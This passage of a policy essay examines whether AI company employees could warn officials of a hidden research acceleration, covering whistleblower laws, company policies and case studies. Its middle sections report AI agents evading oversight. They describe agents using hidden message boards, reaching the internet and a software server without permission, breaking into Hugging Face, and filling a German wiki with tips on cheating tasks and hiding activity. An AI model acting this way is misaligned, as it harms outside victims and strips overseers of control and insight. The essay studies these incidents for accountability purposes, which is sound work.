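The evaluators' position resembles an earlier problem with Sarbanes-Oxley, where a narrow definition of who was covered could defeat a good case before anyone looked at the evidence. According to a 2010 complaint by Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy, which Gitau and colleagues cite, officials had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress later changed the law's wording.

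#### Where the bills stand

Senator Chuck Grassley's bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. His office reported in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in support of the bill. More than a year after introducing it, Grassley tried a faster route by submitting an amendment to the annual defence bill with Chris Coons, a Democrat (Congressional Record, 24 June 2026). Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment's protections as nearly identical to those in the original bill.

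Congress passes a defence bill every year, so offering the proposal as an amendment to that bill gave it its best chance of a vote. But senators submitted more than 200 amendments that day, and the clerk recorded this one as "ordered to lie on the table", which means only that the Senate could take it up later. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December 2026. If the final version leaves the amendment out and Congress doesn't pass the original bill separately, the proposal will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

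The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is at an even earlier stage. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published it in June as a discussion draft. Its whistleblower section opens in almost the same words as Grassley's ban on retaliation. The draft would also require large developers to hire licensed auditors and give them access to records and staff, so the engineer might be able to answer an auditor's question without coming forward.

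The draft contains a section on the "federalization" of state laws that regulate the development of AI models. Depending on the final wording, this could override parts of California's SB 53. The engineer might still be better off, because SB 53 barely helps them, but safety staff could be worse off if the federal protections turned out weaker.

### Who may hear a protected report

A report that qualifies under one of these laws can still lose its protection if it goes to the wrong person. The table shows who can receive a report and what an employee could gain by winning a retaliation case.

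| Law | Who may receive the report | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Federal agencies, Congress, managers | Job back, lost pay with interest, damages |
| Federal contractor law | Congress, inspectors general, some other officials, managers | Job back, lost pay, damages |
| California's general law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Lost pay, damages, legal fees |
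| SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can investigate | Court order against retaliation, legal fees, other state remedies |
| New York's Section 740 | Managers, then public bodies | Job back, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages |
| EU directive | Company channels, public authorities, sometimes the public | Set by each country |
| British law | Employer, listed regulators, sometimes the press | Compensation with no upper limit |
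| Grassley's bill | Congress, regulators, law enforcement, managers | Job back, double lost pay, damages, legal fees |

None of the American laws in the table lists journalists or private safety groups as recipients of protected reports. If the engineer tells a reporter about the acceleration, her employer can usually dismiss her and may sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. Federal labour law lets employees discuss pay and working conditions with the press, but the speed of AI research is neither.

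She takes much the same risk if she tells a safety organisation without permission. Even an evaluator under contract to the company isn't a public authority, so she could tell it only what the company had agreed to share. A dispute over that limit can end in dismissal, as it did for three OpenAI researchers in October 2026. She can speak much more safely to her own lawyer, who has to keep the conversation confidential.

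AIWI offers a service called Third Opinion for people who aren't sure whether a concern is serious. They can anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The engineer might ask whether a fourfold speed-up would be dangerous under certain conditions, without saying that it had happened.

#### Should the law protect disclosures to the press?

Gitau and colleagues would protect a public disclosure if the employee has already reported the danger and nobody has acted within a reasonable time, if the danger is serious and imminent, or if reporting through official channels would be futile or would lead to retaliation or the hiding of evidence. They would not protect disclosures of classified information.

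They overstate the case when they call protection for going directly to the public unprecedented in the United States, because federal employees already have some. Chambers, for example, won her case even though she had made her statements to a newspaper. The proposal would be new for private companies in the United States, but European and British law already protect some public disclosures by private-sector staff. Under the EU directive, people who have reported to an authority can generally go public if it takes no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They need not wait if the danger is imminent.

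The case for such a rule is unusually strong when a company hides an acceleration. An official who receives the engineer's report may have no power to act, because the company has broken no law. If Kokotajlo is right that the White House would be in on the secret, some officials might prefer to suppress the report. Congress could pass a new law, but that would be easier if voters knew why it was necessary.

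Gitau and colleagues also argue that protecting public disclosure could reduce the need for burdensome regulation, since companies could move quickly and staff would alert the public if something went wrong. This approach relies heavily on employees, who often keep quiet even when the law protects them.

Companies have good reasons to resist legal protection for employees who go to the press. A newspaper can't keep a report confidential while someone checks it, and an employee who is mistaken could cause a panic. Careless disclosures could also show rivals or foreign governments how to speed up their own research. Transformer reports that executives fear letting staff release trade secrets in the name of whistleblowing. If any employee could lawfully go to the press, a company might tell fewer people about its most important work, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers.

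Much of the security objection concerns methods, which a warning about speed need not include. METR published its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up although the company had redacted much of the evidence. A law could similarly protect employees' statements about how fast research is moving, how far ahead the best internal model is and what danger follows, while leaving companies free to punish anyone who publishes code or training methods. Such a law would not remove the risk of false alarms, but it would protect the information the public most needs with fairly little harm to the company.

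### Trade secrets, classified work and arbitration

The engineer may face a lawsuit even if she reports to the right official. A company could claim that its research speed, or the way it divides its computing power, is a trade secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She would therefore be immune if she reported a suspected misleading statement to investors, but probably not if she reported an acceleration that she thought was dangerous but legal.

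California's general whistleblower law also has an exception that lets employers act against staff who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets. The whistleblower section of SB 53 has no such exception, which gives covered employees another advantage over her.

How she gathers evidence also matters, because Grassley's bill protects "any lawful act" of providing information. If she copied thousands of internal files, the company could argue that it fired her for taking them rather than for her report. She would be safer describing what she had seen and telling officials which records to request.

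#### When the work is classified

The US government can classify information that it owns, controls or has paid a company to produce. It can't normally classify a private company's research just because the results are important. The engineer's knowledge might become classified if the project turned into government work, as it partly does in *AI 2027*.

If the information is classified, an employee can lawfully tell far fewer people. She can take it to an inspector general with the right clearance or, through set procedures, to the intelligence committees of Congress. Giving it to a reporter can be a crime, and American courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence. The law that protects federal contractors' staff also has exceptions for intelligence work.

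Officials who wanted to keep the project secret could press her employer to retaliate against her. In May, the Senate passed a bill that aims to protect defence contractors' staff from retaliation ordered by a federal employee, according to the Congressional Record's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would close a gap that matters if a company and the government are keeping the secret together, but it would not allow her to tell the public.

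#### Disputes behind closed doors

Many employment contracts require *arbitration*, in which a private arbitrator rather than a court settles disputes. Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit, but it is usually confidential, so colleagues and the public may never learn what the employee alleged.

Meta has used an arbitration clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical book about the company. Transformer reports that the clause barred her from promoting the book. On stage in London in late 2025, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation approached the subject of Facebook.

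The engineer could take a Sarbanes-Oxley claim to court even if her contract required arbitration. Her claims under California law might have to go to an arbitrator, because federal law generally overrides state rules that restrict arbitration. Grassley's bill would let her refuse arbitration. It would also stop a company from using a contract to remove her rights, but would not forbid misleading clauses in the contract. An employee who believed such a clause might stay silent, so Gitau and colleagues want to ban agreements that discourage protected reports, as an SEC rule already does for reports to that agency.

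### What the companies promise

A company can promise its staff more than the law requires. It could tell engineers to report any large acceleration, name an outside official to receive their reports, and guarantee that those who report keep their shares. The policies that leading developers have published are much less specific.

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. There had also been complaints that its confidentiality terms seemed to require staff to get permission before talking to regulators. OpenAI said it had never barred staff from reporting to them. Transformer finds the policy general and says it offers few guarantees. Reports under the policy go through the company's legal team, which would also defend the company if the employee later sued.

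Anthropic was about to publish its own whistleblowing policy in December 2025, which would make it the second major AI company to do so. The company had already promised in its 2024 safety policy that staff could report breaches of that policy anonymously, and that it would not use non-disparagement terms to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. That goes further than a promise not to obstruct regulators. But the engineer would need permission to reveal confidential research figures, and freedom to criticise the company does not include that.

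Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not answer Transformer's questions about whether they would publish their whistleblowing policies. Another AI company, which AIWI did not name, sent the group a legal demand to stop a campaign that encouraged companies to publish theirs.

Publishing a policy also doesn't show whether it works. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, wants companies to report how often staff use their internal channels and what happens to the complaints. OpenAI had not committed to this by December 2025. These figures would help the engineer judge whether the company was likely to act on her concern. If 40 colleagues had raised safety concerns and the company had acted on 25 of them, she might reasonably try the internal channel first, but if nobody had ever used it, she would have to wonder why.

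## Whether a warning would be recognised, believed and in time

Legal protection and a good internal channel only help an employee who has realised that something is wrong. She also needs a listener who believes her and can act before the acceleration is over. Nobody has yet had to report a hidden acceleration, but many other facts about AI companies have come out since 2023, and those cases give some idea of who uncovers such things and how long it takes.

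### How twelve hidden facts came out

| Hidden fact | Became public | Who revealed it first | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had a project called Q*, which some staff thought might be a breakthrough | November 2023 | Unnamed people familiar with it | Unknown |
| OpenAI could cancel the vested equity of people who left without signing a release | May 2024 | A former employee | Years |
| OpenAI was building a reasoning model code-named Strawberry | July 2024 | A leak to the press | Unknown, but two months before release |
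| OpenAI had cut safety tests from months to days | April 2025 | Anonymous insiders | Unknown |
| Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos | March 2026 | A journalist, in files the company had left unsecured | 30 days after first internal use |
| AI agents had broken into Hugging Face | July 2026 | The victim | 3 to 5 days |
| OpenAI's agents had been passing each other notes since May | August 2026 | OpenAI | About 3 months |
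| Anthropic's research had sped up | August 2026 | Anthropic | Less than a year |
| OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, might be harder to monitor | September 2026 | A press report, source unknown | Same week as the launch |
| OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website | September 2026 | Outside researchers | Up to 4 months |
| OpenAI's agents had misbehaved towards more than 100 organisations | October 2026 | OpenAI | Unknown |
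| Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared their unreleased models were too dangerous to release | November 2026 | Unnamed people familiar with the debates | Unknown |

Insiders, or unnamed people who were probably insiders, were the first source in five of the twelve cases. The companies were the first source in three, and a victim, a group of outside researchers and a journalist were each the first source in one. The source in the remaining case, the Astra story, is not public.

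The list is a selection and leaves out everything that is still secret, so these numbers are not success rates. The delay is also unknown for most of the leaks, because only the anonymous source knows when they learned the secret.

Claude Mythos was revealed by a draft blog post that Anthropic had left in a publicly searchable data store, not by an employee. Fortune (2026) published the story on 26 March. According to Quartz, a Fortune reporter found the files, and one of the two outside researchers who assessed them counted nearly 3,000 that Anthropic had never published. Anthropic blamed human error. The staff's silence for a month is only weak evidence against relying on employees for a warning. If 500 people knew and each had a 0.1% chance of talking in that month, the chance that at least one of them would talk was only about 39%.

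The speed-up of Anthropic's research is the entry closest to a hidden acceleration. Anthropic disclosed it in August, and METR published its own estimate of the speed-up in October. As far as outsiders know, no employee leaked it beforehand, but employees had little reason to, because Anthropic was not trying to hide it.

Outsiders did best where AI agents had left traces on other people's computers. A company that only made its own research faster would leave no such traces and no victim to complain. Outside researchers would therefore be much less likely to find an acceleration by themselves.

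### What OpenAI's staff saw and missed

People can have the evidence in front of them and still miss what it means, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives these dates:

- **Around 26 May:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security tool detected agents probing the research network. Responders traced this to a cybersecurity test and found that the agents were using a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
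- **5 July:** After an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken control of the server that supplied them with software. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found. Cybersecurity tests resumed two days later.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **19 July:** OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, and a day later it linked this to the break-in.

A team had therefore seen an early sign more than six weeks before the break-in. But OpenAI acknowledges that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered. Each group of staff seems to have treated its part as a local problem.

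An acceleration could go unnoticed in the same way if an engineer sees a busy cluster, a recruiter sees fewer vacancies, and nobody has the job of combining such observations.

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew whose model was responsible. It used AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. Fortune (2026) concluded that OpenAI apparently had not known its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face announced it. Insiders spoke up after the disclosure. Smith's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* cites a Reuters investigation of 24 July in which sources said OpenAI had failed to notice the hack for a week.

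#### The German website

In the other big incident of the summer, people at OpenAI knew about it and kept quiet. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) describes how agents turned DseWiki, a German site for programmers, into a message board. They made more than 15,000 edits, sharing ways to cheat on tasks and hide what they were doing. The edits began in May, and the site's moderator was deleting pages in June. Researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, found the pages in late August while searching the web for unauthorised agents.

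Insiders then gave Reuters information that the researchers could not easily have learned from the site. They said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks (Nolan writes that it was reportedly months). Four people said that some inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

The search went much faster once people knew what to look for. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers kept finding new sites, and Fortune (2026) reported 12 more within five days of the first story. An insider's tip could speed up inspectors' search for a hidden acceleration in the same way, but they would have to search inside the company, where volunteers can't go.

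OpenAI admitted that its incident reporting needed to improve, according to *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Euronews, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Congressman Pat Ryan promised hearings if the Democrats won the House, which they did in November. Ryan had also said that OpenAI was refusing to tell members of Congress about other incidents, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026). Even officials who believe a warning may learn little more if they cannot compel the company to answer.

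### Whether insiders agree on the signs

An employee can report an intelligence explosion only if she can tell that one has begun. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and asked them what signs they would look for. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

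Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they did not agree on what would show that it was taking off. Milestones came up in 22 interviews, but the most common, coding ability, came up only eight times. Demonstrations, such as an AI system training a model by itself, were mentioned five times, and large gains in researchers' productivity three times. One person suggested a tenfold gain. Two people said they would take it as a sign if companies began keeping their best models to themselves.

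Several of these signs have since appeared, but they are not conclusive evidence of a hidden acceleration. OpenAI's agents now handle some research tasks that take people days, and Anthropic held Mythos back for months, yet METR found that Anthropic's pace had only about doubled. An employee who had warned of an acceleration at the first of these milestones would have been too early, and her colleagues would have had reason to doubt her next warning.

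The definition of an intelligence explosion can also get in the way of a warning. Field and colleagues told participants that, past a certain point, an explosion sustains itself without human intervention. By that standard, the San Francisco engineer whose company works four times as fast can honestly say that no explosion is under way, because people still approve the work. One company researcher in the study thought automation was gradual and had already begun. Someone with that view may never reach a moment that seems to call for a warning.

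An official who asked an academic for a second opinion might hear a different view. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One PhD student said that academics who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers have seen more evidence, but people who expect fast progress are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies gain from impressive claims.

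The divide may have narrowed since then. Chan, Winter and colleagues took up the question a year later in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The group includes OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

The interview study is small. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have had stronger views than the rest. The paper's abstract and main text also differ on how many expected secrecy. In the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced research systems for internal use. In the main text, only half of the 20 people with a clear answer expected companies to keep such models internal, and 20% expected public release.

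### Why a true warning can sound like advertising

AI companies often announce that AI is speeding up their research. The claim impresses investors and potential hires, and outsiders can rarely check it. When an alarmed employee makes the same claim, a listener may dismiss it as publicity, especially if the employee owns shares. A company that wanted to discredit future leaks could encourage exaggerated rumours about its progress.

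News reports about Q*, an OpenAI project, conflicted over whether a warning had reached the board. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two people who said that staff researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. OpenAI acknowledged the project in an internal email after Reuters contacted it, and Fortune (2023) wrote that Q* could reportedly do well on basic mathematical tests. But a source told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter.

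Reuters reported in 2024 that Q* was an earlier name for Strawberry, the project that led to o1. The researchers had been right that the work was important, but the threat to humanity was at best a long way off. In November 2023 an outsider had no way to tell which part of the warning was sound.

#### A false alarm at Google

Insiders can also be sincerely wrong. Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, was testing whether a language model called LaMDA used discriminatory language when he came to believe it was sentient. In June 2022 he told the *Washington Post*, and he published a long conversation in which LaMDA described a fear of being switched off. Google said its experts had reviewed his concerns and that the evidence did not support them. Few AI researchers agreed with him. Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July.

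Lemoine had inside access and a real transcript, but the transcript could not settle whether the model had feelings, because a model trained on human writing can claim to have feelings whether or not it does. An acceleration is easier to check, because if it is real, it should show up in dated test scores and computing records. But an employee who reported only her amazement at a new model would have evidence about as inconclusive as Lemoine's.

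#### Evidence that would persuade an official

These kinds of evidence would probably count for most:

- results from the same test on internal models of different dates, with the computing power that each model needed
- records that the company keeps for its own purposes, such as job schedules and the split of computing power
- a direct comparison, in which an evaluator gives the same tasks to the best internal model and the best public one
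- a prediction that comes true, such as the score that the company will announce for its next model.

An employee can build credibility without documents by making a prediction that comes true. If she tells an official in March what the company will announce in June, and she is right, the official has good reason to take her next message seriously. But this takes three months, and it proves only that she has access to the figures.

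A rough calculation illustrates how much a check can add. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that a company is hiding an acceleration. Suppose also that an employee would report a real one half the time, and that there is a 10% chance of a mistaken report if nothing is going on. By Bayes' rule, a report raises the official's estimate to

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 21%

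The official then looks at the computing records. Suppose the records would support a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. If they support this claim, the official's estimate rises from 21% to about 83%. A second employee as reliable as the first would instead raise it to only about 57%, and probably less, since colleagues can share the same mistake. An official without the power to demand records may therefore remain undecided even after hearing from several people.

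### What the staff warnings of 2026 led to

AI staff gave many public warnings in 2026. In February, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within about a week (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). The letter with 1,100 signatures followed in July, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September.

The warning in November came closest to describing a hidden acceleration. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some people wanted to reserve future models for internal use, which would widen the gap between internal and public models. Others wanted to stop training new models.

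Readers had some reason to believe this, because they had already seen what unreleased models could do. An Anthropic mathematician had used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, and an internal OpenAI model had carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. But Mills's sources mainly described a gap and their fears about it. An official would still have needed measurements to find out whether research had sped up since the summer.

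In response, OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security, and its spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Most of what followed the year's warnings was voluntary, including the White House accord in September and the dates for hiring auditors, which the White House announced nine days after Mills's article. The staff warnings may have contributed, but so may the agent incidents, and their effects are hard to separate.

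The incidents led governments to act more firmly. By early October, according to Nolan, California's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity risks, and the Federal Trade Commission had begun investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Officials had a date, a victim and possible lawbreaking to investigate. Someone reporting an acceleration might have none of these, so she would probably get a quicker response if she could connect the speed of the research to a specific accident or near miss.

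### How long a warning takes

There is little data on how quickly insiders report wrongdoing. In Beri and Baker's 30 cases, at least 67% of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. In the 19 cases where the wrongdoing was ongoing and has a known end date, it lasted a median of about three years and a mean of about seven. The longest of these cases lasted 38 years.

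The three years include the time before the whistleblower found out and the time it took to stop the wrongdoing afterwards, so they do not measure hesitation. A report "within a year" may have come after a day or after eleven months. The sample also leaves out people who never spoke up.

Part of the delay comes from reporting to the employer first. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, while at least 83% of the final ones went outside. If managers are hiding an acceleration, reporting internally first gives them time to find out who is worried.

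All this is much faster than the sixteen years at Biopreparat, but it could still be too slow. Suppose an acceleration lasts six months at four times the earlier pace. The company would make two years' progress in that time, and an employee who took nine months to speak would do so after the acceleration had ended.

Governments and evaluators also need time. The Hugging Face case probably went faster than most would, because OpenAI admitted its part and let investigators in. Three researchers spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) 36 days after the company's disclosure. California's subpoena came about ten weeks after the disclosure.

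### Preparing the channel in advance

Those who favour relying on staff for warnings can reply that much of this delay comes from a lack of preparation. Before any warning arrives, a government could name an office to receive it, tell staff what they may report, and decide which evidence would lead to an inspection. An employee would then not have to find the right official or decide alone whether a fourfold speed-up is worth reporting.

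The durations in this table are guesses, meant only to illustrate where preparation could save time:

| Step | Without preparation | With a standing channel |
|---|---|---|
| Realising that research has sped up | 2 months | 1 month |
| Deciding to speak | 3 months | 2 weeks |
| Trying managers first | 2 months | None |
| Checking the claim | 3 months | 1 month |
| Deciding what to do | 2 months | 2 weeks |
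| Total | 12 months | 3 months |
| Progress in that time at four times the earlier pace | 4 years' worth | 1 year's worth |

Even the prepared route would lose a year's worth of progress, so it would work much better against an acceleration lasting a year than one lasting three months. Regular visits like those Baker and colleagues propose could save more time.

The agreed evidence should be something an ordinary employee can recognise. A regulator might ask staff to report when the best internal model has been well ahead of the best public one on a fixed set of tests for more than three months. It might also ask whether the computing power needed to reach a given score is falling faster than before. If that amount used to halve every eight months and now halves every two, progress on this measure is four times as fast. An engineer could report either fact without deciding whether it amounts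 to an intelligence explosion.

Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed doubted that fixed limits could work. One said that the more concrete a limit is, the less it has to do with the danger people are worried about. Another expected any limit chosen now to look "pretty silly" in hindsight. These objections are strong against a limit that automatically stops research, but weaker against one that only starts an inspection, because a false alarm would then take up some of the company's staff time and the regulator could revise the limit every few months. The interviews are consistent with this, since participants were split over strict limits but almost all favoured more transparency.

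The office would also need enough people to read the tips it received. According to figures that Beri and Baker cite, the SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 whistleblowers. Other tips may also have been useful, since awards only follow large penalties and often come years after a tip. But a warning about an AI company could easily wait months among so many tips. An office that dealt only with AI would receive far fewer and could hire people able to judge them.

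Employees would have to know about the office and trust it before they had anything to report. Beri and Baker note that other whistleblower programmes started slowly, possibly because few people had heard of them, and suggest compulsory training for staff. If a government opened the office only after hearing rumours of an acceleration, the first useful tips might well arrive after the acceleration was over.
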